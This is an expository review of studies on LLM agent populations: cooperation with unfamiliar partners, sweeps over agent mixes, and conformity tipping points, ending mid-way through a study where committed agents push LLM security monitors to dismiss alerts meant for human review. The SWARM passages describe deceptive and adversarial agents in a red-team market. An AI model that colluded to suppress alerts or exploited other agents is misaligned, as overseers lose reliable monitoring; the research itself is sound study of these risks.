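Language models might do better with unfamiliar partners, since they are trained on a great deal of text about how people behave and can talk to their partners. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest at the NeurIPS 2024 conference that applied Melting Pot's approach to language model agents. Twenty-five teams submitted agents for five text-based worlds, in which characters haggle over fruit, agree on a pub or decide whether to strike. All agents ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the teams wrote the code around it, such as its memory. Teams could practise on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the agents on 14 hidden ones, in resident and visitor modes.

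The average score was 0.426, on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible result) to 1 (the highest). Only five agents clearly beat a baseline the organisers supplied. Scores tended to be 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation or keeping to a convention.

Several teams reported that their agents did much better in practice than in the final test, and Smith and colleagues suspect that the agents had overfitted to the practice scenarios. But the hidden test scenarios had different settings as well as different partners, so the drop can't be attributed to the partners alone. The small model also sometimes failed by producing irrelevant text, which is weak evidence about its ability to cooperate.

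*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and controlled the partners more tightly. In its game, six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p. If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40(1 − p) on average, which is more than 20 when p is below one half and less when it is above.

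When playing with copies of themselves, four of the five models paid about 20 units each at every risk level above zero. This looks like sensible co-operation when the risk is high, but it wastes money when the risk is low. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, human groups reached the target in half their games at 90 per cent risk and in none at 10 per cent.

The researchers then had each model play with five scripted players. The best response was to pay nothing, both when the five never paid, because one player cannot reach the target alone, and when they always paid 4, because they reach it without help. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid about 14 units in the first case and 11 in the second, and Qwen3-235B paid about 30 and 20. An agent that doesn't know its partners may have good reason to pay at first, while it finds out what they do. But Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 kept paying large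 amounts after the outcome was settled. Poor arithmetic may explain some of this, because the prompt did not display the running total.

Over 1,000 games with scripted partners, the models made the best response in 186, and in all of those it happened to be the equal split. The study's title is slightly misleading, though, because the models did react to their partners, but seldom in the way that would have earned them the most. For four of the models, the type of partner accounted for 69 to 92 per cent of the variation in what they paid when their partners paid a fixed amount.

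Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, but when one was replaced with Qwen3-235B, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen3-235B usually pays 2 units for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so the pool falls short at 5 × 20 + 18 = 118. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5, which tend to pay slightly more than they need to, did better with the same newcomer. Qwen3-235B showed the same habit when playing with its own copies, so a developer could have predicted the shortfall from its round-by-round payments there, but not from the Gemini group's success rate alone.

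These results come from one game, played in English ten times per condition, and they depend on the instructions. With neutral wording and no risk of catastrophe, Claude Haiku 4.5 paid 18 units. When also told that only its own cash mattered, it paid 0.3. The two versions are different types in the sense used here, although the model is the same. The tests with scripted and mixed partners used only the original instructions.

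Evidence from other games is partly similar. Huynh and colleagues cite work in which language models contributed the same amount to a public good even when it returned nothing, and other work in which agents co-operated less with partners unlike themselves.

### What held-out partners can establish

One failure with an unfamiliar partner refutes the claim that an agent works with anybody, but a pass is harder to interpret. Suppose a developer draws 60 partners at random from the population that the agent will join, and none of them causes a failure. If 5 per cent of that population caused failures, the chance of missing them all would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent, so the developer can be fairly confident that the true share is below 5 per cent. This reasoning requires a random draw from the deployed population, but test designers choose the partners themselves. Testing with 60 partners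 of only three types might reveal a lot about how the agent fares with those types but nothing about how it fares with a fourth.

Designers are limited by what they can build as well as what they can think of. For one Melting Pot game, Leibo and colleagues wanted partners that could be trusted to guard one entrance to an orchard while the focal agent guarded the other. No algorithm they knew of reliably produced such trust, so they penalised the background agents for crossing an invisible line down the middle of each room. Each agent then stayed on its own side and looked like a dependable partner. This workaround produced one kind of behaviour, which the designers could already describe.

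Other people's agents can widen the range. The last round of the Concordia contest used the best submissions as one another's partners, which brought in types that the organisers had not designed. All of these still ran on one language model and had been written for the same contest. A trained attacker, as in the Go experiments, can find a harmful type that nobody had in mind, but it says nothing about that type's likely share in use. (A later section covers training against a range of possible mixes.)

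Even when a test includes a type of partner, it usually covers only a few proportions of that type in the group. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the group-reward agents earned 22.8 with no defectors and 6.6 with two defectors among eight players. It is unclear from these two figures whether a single defector would have caused most of the drop. To find out, researchers have to change the mix one agent at a time.

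## What do simulations show when the mix is varied step by step?

A *sweep* is a series of simulations in which researchers change the mix in steps and hold everything else fixed. For the Prisoner's Dilemma in the previous section, they would run the eight players with no defectors, then one, and so on up to eight.

### Designing a sweep

Researchers begin by choosing which agent types to vary and which outcome to measure. They have to keep the rules and payoffs the same in every run, since changing either could alter the outcome by itself. Most simulations also involve chance, so each mix needs several runs with different random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random-number generator).

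Repetition matters most at mixes where the outcome varies from run to run. If half of all runs at some mix fail, the standard error of the estimated failure rate is 22 percentage points with five runs and 3.5 with 200. Averages can also mislead at these mixes, because a mean score of 0.5 could come from runs that were all mediocre or from a set in which half went well and half failed badly. Looking at the individual runs distinguishes the two cases.

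Simulating every possible mix is seldom practical. For n agents of k types, there are C(n + k − 1, k − 1) possible mixes, which gives 455 for 12 agents of 4 types and 10,626 for 20 agents of 5 types. At 20 runs per mix, the second case requires 212,520 simulations.

*Deliberative Curation* (2026) tests a protocol by which agents jointly maintain a knowledge base. The study uses 100 scripted agents of seven types and tries two of the roughly 1.7 billion possible mixes. Between the milder mix and the harsher one, the share of honest agents falls from 40 to 25 per cent, the share of malicious agents rises from 10 to 20 per cent, and three other shares also change. This is a sensible stress test, but if the protocol does worse in the harsher mix, nobody can tell which of the five changes is responsible.

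Researchers can test fewer mixes by varying one type's share and keeping the others in proportion, although this can miss harm that appears only when two types are both common. They can also start with widely spaced mixes and add more where the results change quickly. Suppose a group of 64 contains two types, and tests with 0, 16, 32, 48 and 64 agents of the first type show a collapse somewhere between 32 and 16. Researchers can test the midpoint of that range, then the midpoint of whichever half contains the collapse, and find the exact point after four more mixes. This takes nine tests, compared with 65 to test every possible mix. It would miss a second collapse that began and ended between two of the first five points.

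Live language models are expensive to run, so sweeps that use them tend to be coarse. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), ten agents repeatedly decide how much to contribute to a common pool, and each group contains zero, one or two "anchor" agents. The study runs 108 games across three models and several other settings, but only three games for each combination. If co-operation failed half the time under some combination, all three games would still succeed one time in eight.

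Researchers at Anthropic let swarms of 10 to 80 agents build computer games for 12 hours at a time. They varied the size of the swarm and the generation of the model, but not the mix. As swarms grew, a smaller fraction of the agents' proposed code changes was merged into the shared program. Varying the mix at only one group size would not reveal an effect like this.

### Hundreds of agents in three games

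Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, avoided most of the computation by asking a language model for a strategy once instead of asking it for every move. The model first describes a strategy in words, then translates it into a program that picks each move based on the history of the game, without further calls to the model. For groups of 256 agents alone, the sweep involves about 263 million moves for each model in each game.

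The three models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. For each game, every model wrote 512 strategies under a "Collective" instruction, with words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and 512 under a "Selfish" one, with words such as "opportunistic" or "self-interested". The researchers formed groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 players, each with strategies from a single model. They tested every possible split between Collective and Selfish strategies, drawing 200 random groups for each split.

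Each game lasts 20 rounds. In every round, each player either co-operates or defects, and players can see how many others co-operated but not who they were. Willis and colleagues add up all the players' rewards and rescale the total, which they call *welfare efficiency*, so that 0 is the worst possible result and 1 is the best.

In the Public Goods Game, each player has one unit per round and either keeps it or contributes it. Contributions double, and all n players share them equally. With n_c contributors, everyone receives 2n_c/n, and those who kept their unit have that 1 unit as well. Each player earns 2 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. But a contributor gets back only 2/n of their own unit, which is half a unit in a group of 4 and less than a hundredth in a group of 256.

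In the Collective Risk Dilemma, a disaster strikes unless at least half the players contribute. Everyone receives 2 if the group averts the disaster, and each player who doesn't contribute keeps an additional 1 whether or not it happens. The total reward is highest when exactly half the group contributes, because any further contribution is wasted. In a group of 64, the total reward for a round drops from 160 to 33 when the number of contributors falls from 32 to 31.

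In the Common Pool Resource game, players harvest from a shared stock, such as a forest. If the stock is S, a restrained player takes S/2n and an intensive one takes S/n. What is left then regrows, up to a maximum of k:

S_next = min(S′ + 2S′(1 − S′/k), k), where S′ = S n_c/2n is the stock left after the harvest and n_c is the number of restrained players.

If everyone shows restraint, half of a full forest remains after the harvest and grows back completely. If everyone harvests intensively, the forest is gone for good after one round. For mixes in between, the formula implies that the forest can last only if more than two-thirds of the players show restraint, assuming that share stays constant. This is because the harvest leaves a fraction n_c/2n of the stock, and a small remaining stock roughly triples when it regrows, so 3n_c/2n must be greater than 1.

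### Where welfare fell

Welfare fell in all three games when Selfish strategies became common enough, but the fall came at different points:

| Game | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Goods | Collapsed at around 40% Collective | Good even with no Collective strategies | Collapsed at around 40% Collective, almost to the worst possible result |
| Collective Risk | High welfare needed about 40% Collective | Needed about 50% | Needed about 45% |
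| Common Pool Resource | High in all-Collective groups of every size; larger groups did worse with a Selfish majority | Good in every mix with 4 players; only 0.5 with 64 players, all Collective | Same pattern as Claude |

In the Public Goods game, the sudden drop in welfare must come from strategies reacting to one another, not from the game's rules. A round's total reward is n + n_c, so welfare efficiency is the fraction of moves that were contributions. If every strategy contributed at a fixed rate, welfare would fall in a straight line as Selfish strategies replaced Collective ones.

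Willis and colleagues print the program closest to the average of each set. GPT's typical Collective program contributes in the first round, and afterwards whenever at least half the group contributed in the previous round. Its typical Selfish program doesn't contribute at first, starts once at least half of the others have contributed in two consecutive rounds, and defects in the last round.

Suppose a group of 64 contains only copies of these two programs. With 32 Collective players, half the group contributes at the start, the Selfish players start contributing in the third round, and welfare efficiency is 0.925. With 31 Collective players, the first round falls one contribution short of half, everyone defects from the second round on, and efficiency is 0.024. An all-Selfish group scores 0 and an all-Collective group scores 1, so a straight line between them would put the group with 31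 Collective players at 0.48. The real groups contained many different programs, so their collapse may have been less abrupt and may not have happened at exactly half.

In the Collective Risk Dilemma, larger groups with a Selfish majority did worse than smaller ones. Chance alone would produce such an effect. If each player independently contributed 40 per cent of the time, the threshold of half the group contributing would be met in 52 per cent of rounds with 4 players, about 7 per cent with 64, and less than 0.1 per cent with 256. If players contributed 60 per cent of the time, larger groups would meet the threshold more reliably. A test with four agents can therefore overestimate or underestimate how well a deployment of hundreds will do, even when the mix is the same.

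Some strategies also depend on the number of opponents who contribute rather than the proportion. In the Public Goods Game, Claude's typical Selfish program may contribute once two opponents have done so. That is two-thirds of its opponents in a group of 4, but under 1 per cent in a group of 256.

### Why the models rank differently in each game

Gemini was the most robust model in the Public Goods Game, and Claude needed the fewest Collective strategies in the Collective Risk Dilemma. In the Common Pool Resource game, Gemini performed well in small groups but poorly in large ones. A developer who ran only one of these sweeps could easily pick the wrong model for a different task.

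Each game favours different habits. Gemini's Selfish strategies were more likely than the other models' to contribute in the first round, and Willis and colleagues consider this the key to its robustness in the Public Goods Game. Its Collective strategies, on the other hand, were the least co-operative of the three. In the Common Pool Resource game they chose restraint in 33 per cent of the situations tested, compared with 51 per cent for Claude and 67 per cent for GPT. Since a forest needs restraint from more than two-thirds of the players, this may be why Gemini's large groups did so badly, though the study does not test that explanation. (The percentages come from games with four players and seven rounds, and three-quarters of the situations are final rounds, so they are a rough guide at best.)

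In the Collective Risk Dilemma, a group needs only half its members to contribute, but GPT's Collective strategies contributed in 91 per cent of the situations tested. All three models did best when about half the strategies were Collective, and wasted contributions above that share.

A flat curve can also mean that the two types are not very different. For each model, Willis and colleagues measured the distance between the average Collective and the average Selfish strategy, relative to the typical spread within a set. In the Public Goods Game, this distance was 2.0 for Claude, 1.8 for GPT and 0.9 for Gemini. Replacing a Collective strategy with a Selfish one therefore changes less in a Gemini group, which probably explains some of Gemini's apparent robustness.

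Strategies with the same label also vary. In the Common Pool Resource game, for all three models, strategies written in response to the word "collective" itself were closer to the Selfish set than to the other Collective strategies. These strategies make up a quarter of the Collective set, so a group labelled 100 per cent Collective may contain many players that behave much like Selfish ones.

Representing each set by its most typical member can give the opposite result from drawing groups from the whole set. Gemini's typical Selfish program in the Public Goods Game opens by defecting and contributes only after enough others have. A group of its copies would never contribute and would score 0. Groups drawn from the same Selfish set did well, apparently because enough of their members opened by contributing. If "language model under a selfish instruction" counts as one type, a simulation has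 to include the variation within that type.

### Comparisons that change too much at once

Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, present SWARM, a framework for simulating markets of mostly scripted agents under different rules. An automatic score v̂, between −1 and 1, rates each interaction. Task progress counts for 40 per cent of the score. Repeated work, failed checks and the other party's engagement make up the rest. SWARM then converts the score into an estimated probability that the interaction was beneficial:

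p = 1/(1 + e^(−2v̂)).

The main measure of harm is *toxicity*, the average of 1 − p over the interactions that agents accepted. Another measure, the *quality gap*, is the average p of accepted interactions minus the average p of rejected ones. A negative gap means that agents accepted worse interactions, on average, than they rejected. Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge that they have not calibrated p against human judgements. The formula for p also compresses the scale, so even an interaction with a perfect score of 1 has p = 0.88 and counts as 0.12 toxic.

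They ran seven scenarios with five seeds each. These are three of them:

| | Baseline | Strict governance | Adversarial red team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest agents | 3 of 5 | 3 of 7 | 4 of 8 |
| Other agents | 1 opportunistic, 1 deceptive | 2 opportunistic, 1 deceptive, 1 adversarial | 2 adversarial, 2 adaptive adversarial |
| Transaction tax | None | 10% | 5% |
| Toxicity at which an agent is frozen | No limit | 0.35 | 0.60 |
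| Chance of an audit | None | 25% | 15% |
| Gain from a good interaction | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Loss from a bad interaction | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Toxicity | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.308 |
| Total welfare | 181.38 | 108.50 | 110.12 |

Aiersilan and Savitt conclude from the first two columns that strict governance cuts welfare by 40 per cent without improving safety. But the strict scenario also has an extra opportunist and an adversary, so one would expect it to produce more harm if the rules were the same. Equal toxicity could mean that the rules had no effect, or that they offset the effect of a worse population. The payoffs also differ between the two scenarios, so the welfare totals are not on the same scale.

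In the same paper, Aiersilan and Savitt made a cleaner comparison by keeping the strict scenario's seven agents and payoffs and changing one rule at a time. When they raised the freezing limit from 0.35 to 0.80, which makes the rule more lenient, toxicity rose from 0.300 to 0.327 and welfare rose from 108.5 to 147.0. The strict limit therefore did reduce harm in this population, but it also reduced welfare considerably.

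The same series shows why step size matters. Of the five limits tested, 0.35 gave the lowest toxicity, at 0.300, compared with 0.335 at a limit of 0.20 and 0.333 at 0.50. A few more tests between 0.20 and 0.50 would show how wide this dip is and whether a nearby limit works even better.

The paper has no equivalent series for the mix of agents. Its "misalignment sweep" is a single scenario with one mix of ten agents. Interaction stopped in the red-team market, where half the agents were adversarial, but not in another market where three of eight were. Comparing the two can't locate a collapse point, because they also differ in their audits, their payoffs and the presence of opportunists, and only the first has adversaries that adapt. To find a threshold, researchers would have to keep the rules fixed and replace the honest agents one by one.

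The red-team scenario also shows how a measure of harm can miss a breakdown. Its toxicity was 0.308, close to the baseline's 0.300, even though all interaction stopped after an early phase of exploitation and did not resume. Toxicity is averaged over accepted interactions, so the period after the shutdown doesn't affect it. A count of interactions would have shown the shutdown immediately. Whether the shutdown is a safety failure depends on the system's purpose. Stopping all activity may be the right response to an attack on a market of trading agents, but not to one on agents that dispatch ambulances. A sweep should therefore record total harm and the amount of useful activity as well as average toxicity.

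### Do fixed strategies stand for deployed agents?

Deployed agents can often change their plans, exchange messages and learn from experience. The programs in Willis and colleagues' sweep react to other players' moves during a game, but they cannot revise their own rules or send messages. Most of SWARM's agents are simpler still, because they do not respond to taxes or penalties.

In one experiment, Aiersilan and Savitt charged agents for the harm they caused, raising the share charged from none to all in six steps. Welfare fell from 262 to −68, while toxicity stayed at 0.3150 at every step. The scripted agents had no way to respond to the charge, so the experiment could hardly have found a change in toxicity. In a companion simulation that combined the charge with an adaptive acceptance threshold, they report that toxicity fell by 34 per cent.

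Live agents may also differ from scripted ones in how much they do. In another companion experiment, agents running on the language model Llama 3.1 8B made 305 proposals, about eight times as many as the scripted agents, although the payoffs were nearly the same (0.544 and 0.551). A scripted sweep could therefore estimate harm per interaction correctly but greatly underestimate total harm.

Defenders of such sweeps can reply that they take few resources and are meant for comparing designs and finding the regions where a small change in the mix has a large effect, not for forecasting. Willis and colleagues present their results as indications of risk and of differences between models, not as precise predictions.

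The reply is stronger for finding sensitive regions than for comparing designs. Strategies that wait for others to contribute can cause a sudden collapse in many settings, so a developer who has seen one in simulation has good reason to look for it in live agents, though it may occur at a different mix. Comparing designs is riskier, because one design may depend on responses the simulated agents cannot make. A designer who relied on SWARM's scripted agents would have rejected the charge for harm, which seems useful when the system can adapt.

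Fixed strategies are also more realistic for some systems than for others. Willis and colleagues describe assistants that share an online service with limited capacity and make decisions too quickly for users to approve each one. If a developer releases assistants that follow prewritten programs, it can run the sweep on those same programs and read the code of any that cause trouble. The objection to fixed strategies is weaker in this case, although the test would still leave out rival companies' assistants.

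A little evidence suggests that behaviour in live play carries over to written strategies. In the collective-risk experiment of the previous section, live models often contributed more than they needed to, and so did the Collective strategies in Willis and colleagues' version of the game. The two experiments used different instructions, group sizes and payoffs, so the agreement is only suggestive.

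A direct check would be to run live agents at a few mixes chosen from the sweep of coded strategies. For GPT's strategies in the Public Goods Game, the obvious choices are 20, 40 and 60 per cent Collective, since the coded strategies collapsed at around 40. A developer who can run 60 live games would learn more from 20 at each of these mixes than from five or six at each of eleven evenly spaced ones. If live groups did equally well at all three, the collapse would probably be a product of the coded strategies, at least within that range.

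## Can a small group of newcomers change how everyone else behaves?

Co-operation collapsed in the previous section's Public Goods simulations because strategies reacted to how many other players contributed. Agents that join a population can set off a similar reaction. Suppose 100 trading agents share one convention for settling disputes, and 20 agents arrive that always follow another. A sixth of the population now follows the new convention, even though none of the original agents has changed. The original 100 might ignore the newcomers, or they might all adopt the new convention.

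Researchers usually study this question with *committed agents*, which keep to one action whatever the others do. A *tipping point* is the share of committed agents at which the population's previous stable state disappears. Most of the other agents behave roughly as before until the share passes that point, when most of them switch to the committed agents' action.

### Tipping points among people

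In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, two randomly paired members saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they differed. Players saw only their partner's choice and didn't know how large the group was. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always gave a different name.

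In five groups, the confederates made up less than 25 per cent of the population, and on average only 6 per cent of the other members were using the new name at the end. In the other five, they made up 25 to 31 per cent, and a majority of the other members adopted the new name every time. One of the successful groups had just one more confederate than its unsuccessful counterpart, but the two groups contained different people, so chance may have contributed to the difference in outcome.

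Centola and colleagues explain the jump with a model in which each person remembers recent partners and picks the name most likely to match the next one. A memory of about 12 interactions fitted the players' behaviour well. A simplified calculation shows how this produces a tipping point. Suppose each person remembers 12 partners, uses the name that more of them used, and tosses a coin if there is a tie. With 20 per cent confederates, only about 1 per cent of the others meet enough of them to switch, which hardly changes what anyone else sees. With 30 per cent, about 8 per cent switch. The new name then comes up in 35 per cent of encounters, which raises the share who switch to 16 per cent, and the process continues until nearly everyone has switched. The tipping point in this calculation is 24.2 per cent, close to the 24.3 per cent that the researchers' simulations approach in large populations.

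In their model, people with very short memories need fewer confederates, because a few chance encounters can fill a short memory. Centola and colleagues therefore warn against treating 25 per cent as universal. Their players also had no attachment to the names, whereas people often care about real conventions. Later work supports the idea that a tipping point depends on measurable features of a population. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites experiments in which Andreoni and colleagues (2021) used such features to predict where human groups would tip.

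### Conventions among language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) ran a similar game with four language models, using groups of 24 copies of the same model. Randomly paired agents each chose a letter of the alphabet, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five interactions but didn't mention a wider population. The groups still converged on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models.

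Groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when individual agents had no initial preference. Given a choice between Q and M, copies of Llama 3.1 70B picked M 51 per cent of the time in their first interaction, which is not statistically different from an even split. By the third interaction, they picked it 56 per cent of the time. The imbalance came from how the agents reacted to mixed experience. Agents that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, played M next in 85 per cent of cases, while agents that had played Q against M, and then M against Q, played Q next in only 45 per cent. Testing a single agent with an empty memory would therefore not reveal which letter a group prefers.

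Flint Ashery and colleagues then started groups in full agreement on one letter and added committed agents that always played the other. The share needed to overturn the agreement ranged from 2 to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. The lowest figure amounts to one agent in a population of 48, and the highest is a majority. Llama 3.1 70B groups that started with their weaker letter abandoned it without any committed agents. These tipping points depend on behaviour the models learned in training, whereas some engineered systems have a limit on faulty members that follows from their design, as a later section explains.

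The range partly reflects differences in procedure. The 2 per cent figure came from Llama 3 70B, which the researchers tested in larger groups and with a memory of three interactions instead of five. In Centola and colleagues' model, a shorter memory lowers the tipping point. For the other language models, a change counted only if it happened within 30 rounds, so a longer trial might have given lower figures.

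Near a tipping point, identical groups can also end up in different states by chance. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) therefore uses 200 runs for each share of committed agents and defines the tipping point as the smallest share at which at least half the runs change convention. A developer who can't tolerate such a change would need a stricter definition, such as the smallest share at which one run in a hundred changes.

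### Larger groups leave less to chance

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, varied the number of agents without adding any newcomers. Each agent chose between two words and remembered up to five interactions, so it could have only 1,365 different memories. The researchers recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word given each memory, and used these probabilities to simulate populations without querying the models again. According to Quadir's announcement of the study for the university, the populations ranged from two agents to a million.

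An early lucky streak can decide the outcome in a small group, but such streaks cancel out in a large one. When groups of GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended in agreement on "African" rose from 63 per cent in the smallest groups shown to 100 per cent in the largest. For other models and word pairs, the group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000. Group size also changed which word was favoured in one case, where individual Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay" but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

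To predict the behaviour of very large populations, Flint and colleagues write x_k for the share of agents with memory k, and P_k(i, j) for the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The shares then change according to

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

The double sum resembles the formula for harm from random pairings in the second section, but here each encounter also changes the shares. A *fixed point* is a set of shares that no longer changes. It is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. Its *basin of attraction* is the set of starting conditions that lead to it. For most combinations of model and word pair, either agreement on the stronger word was the only stable fixed point, or agreement on each of the two words was stable.

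Committed agents have to move a population out of one basin and into another. In a small group, chance may make the population cross the boundary early or delay the crossing. *Indirect tipping* (2026) found that the critical share of committed agents approached the theoretical value as the population grew, in tests with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 language-model agents.

Each of these populations contained copies of one model, and the results don't show harm directly. Quadir explains that the bias is a mismatch between what agents choose individually and what the group settles on, which is different from a departure from human values.

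### Conformity and bias in one formula

A *response curve* shows how the probability that an agent takes an action depends on how many others take it. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) measured such curves for nine language models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, from "open borders" versus "closed borders" to "cats" versus "dogs". Each group consisted of 50 copies of one model. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw a list of all the other agents' opinions and replied with the opinion it supported. Agents had no memory and did not see their own previous answer.

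Call the two opinions A and B. The state of the group is m, the number of agents supporting A minus the number supporting B, divided by the total. It runs from −1 (everyone supports B) to 1 (everyone supports A). For almost all models and opinion pairs, the probability that an agent chose A closely followed the formula

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh β(m + h)],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures conformity, and a higher β makes the curve steeper. The number h measures bias, and is positive if the model leans towards A. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, the response curve looks like this:

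| Agents supporting A | m | Probability that the next agent chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1 | 3% |
| 25% | −0.5 | 17% |
| 50% | 0 | 60% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 92% |
| 100% | 1 | 99% |

An agent counts as +1 if it chooses A and −1 if it chooses B, so its average contribution is 2P(m) − 1, or tanh β(m + h). The group stops changing, on average, when this equals the current state:

m = tanh β(m + h).

The solutions are the values of m where the graphs of the two sides cross. The left side is a straight line with slope 1, and the right side is an S-curve whose steepest slope is β. If β is 1 or less, the S-curve is never steeper than the line, so they cross once and the group has one stable state. If β is above 1 and the bias is small, they cross three times. The two outer crossings are stable. If m rises slightly past either one, the S-curve is below the line and m falls back, and if m drops slightly,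 the S-curve is above the line and m rises again. Near the middle crossing, m moves away from the crossing instead, so this crossing is the boundary between the two basins of attraction.

A stronger bias slides the S-curve sideways. The middle crossing then moves towards the outer crossing on the disfavoured side, until the two merge and vanish. At that moment the curve just touches the line, so their slopes are equal. The slope of the S-curve at a crossing is β(1 − m²). Setting this to 1 gives |m| = √(1 − 1/β), and putting that value into the equation for the steady state gives the largest bias at which two stable states can exist:

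h_c = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, the limit is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. A bias of 0.1 is within it, so both states are stable. In one, about 99 per cent of agents support A, and in the other only 3 or 4 per cent do. The boundary is at about 40 per cent. A group that starts evenly split will usually move to A, but one that starts with 30 per cent support for A will usually move to B, even though every agent leans slightly towards A.

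De Marzo and colleagues found this pattern in real models. When copies of Gemma 3 27B chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", groups that started evenly split always moved to self-identification. When 45 of the 50 agents started with biological sex classification, virtually every group stayed with it. When the choice was between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", groups moved to renewable energy whatever the starting split. More than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs had two stable states for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60 per cent for a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini.

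To check the limit on h, the researchers chose 20 opinion pairs for each model and started groups with 95 per cent of the agents on the disfavoured side. For most pairs, the formula correctly identified whether the group would stay on that side or return to the favoured one. Five wordings of the prompt all produced S-shaped curves, but β and h changed somewhat, so an opinion pair could have two stable states under one wording and only one under another.

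De Marzo and colleagues call a group "misaligned" when it settles on the opposite of what it would choose from an even start, regardless of which opinion is better. A group that would choose cats from an even start but settles on dogs counts as misaligned, so the 60 per cent figure isn't a rate of harmful outcomes.

### How many committed agents remove a stable state?

The same equation predicts the effect of newcomers. Suppose committed supporters of B join a group that has settled on A, and let z be the number of committed agents per ordinary agent. The ordinary agents now respond to the whole population, whose state is (m − z)/(1 + z), where m still describes the ordinary agents alone. The steady state becomes

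m = tanh β[(m − z)/(1 + z) + h].

As z increases, the stable state near A and the boundary below it move closer together, and the state disappears when they meet. For β = 2 and h = 0.1, this happens at z ≈ 0.28, or just over 14 committed agents per 50 ordinary ones. They then make up 22 per cent of the enlarged population. Solving the equation for different numbers of newcomers shows how little the ordinary agents change before that point:

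| Committed supporters of B, per 50 ordinary agents | Ordinary agents supporting A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 5 | 97% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 14 | 83% |
| 15 | 3% |

These figures are averages for a very large population with the same proportions. In a group of 50 with 14 newcomers, the boundary is only three or four agents below the steady state, so random variation would probably push the group across it soon.

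When the committed agents leave, the group does not return to A. By then only about 3 per cent of the ordinary agents support A. Each ordinary agent sees that nearly everyone else supports B, and so chooses B about 97 per cent of the time. For the group to return to A without outside influence, a chance fluctuation would have to take support for A above the 40 per cent boundary, which would be very rare in a group of 50. Committed supporters of A could also bring the group back. The equation gives z ≈ 0.11, or six per 50, fewer than the 15 it took to remove the A state, because the agents' own bias now helps.

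A group shows *hysteresis* when its present state depends on its past mixes. The mix is the same before the newcomers arrive and after they leave, with 100 per cent ordinary agents of one type, yet the group behaves in opposite ways. If action B is harmful, the same mix has two rates of harm, so the rate can't be written as h(x), a function of the mix x alone, as it has been so far. A test report would have to record how the population reached its current state as well as which agents it contains.

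De Marzo and colleagues added 35 committed agents to a live group of 50 copies of Gemma 3 27B that had settled on "gender self-identification". The group switched to the other opinion and kept it after the 35 agents left. In a second experiment, 225 committed agents changed the opinion of a group that had favoured renewable energy, but the group returned to its original view once they left. The formula predicts this difference, because only the first pair of opinions has two stable states.

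They also raised and lowered the number of committed agents in steps for all nine models, and on average the observed tipping points were close to the predicted ones. But this procedure may exaggerate the hysteresis. They waited only 50 updates after each change before measuring, or about one per ordinary agent. Populations change slowly near a tipping point, so some groups may still have been in a state that had already become unstable. The experiment in which all the committed agents left is better evidence of a lasting change, because it doesn't depend on such small steps.

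Committed agents don't always win the others over. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), making 10 per cent of the agents stubborn moved a population's average opinion by at most 0.15, but the population often failed to agree. The share of runs that reached consensus fell from 91 to 17 per cent for one small model, and from 100 per cent to zero for a Llama model. Disagreement may be harmless among agents that recommend films, but not among vehicles that must agree on who goes first.

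### Forecasting the effect before newcomers arrive

*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) tested whether records from an ordinary population could predict how it would respond to newcomers. In the simulation, 12 copies of Llama 3.1 8B acted as security monitors that either escalated an alert for human review or dismissed it. Random pairs of agents judged the same alert, and each agent's prompt showed its last five interactions. The prompt offered 100 points for matching the partner and took away 50 for differing, so the agents had an explicit reason to conform. After 15 rounds, the researchers replaced some agents with committed ones that always dismissed the alert.

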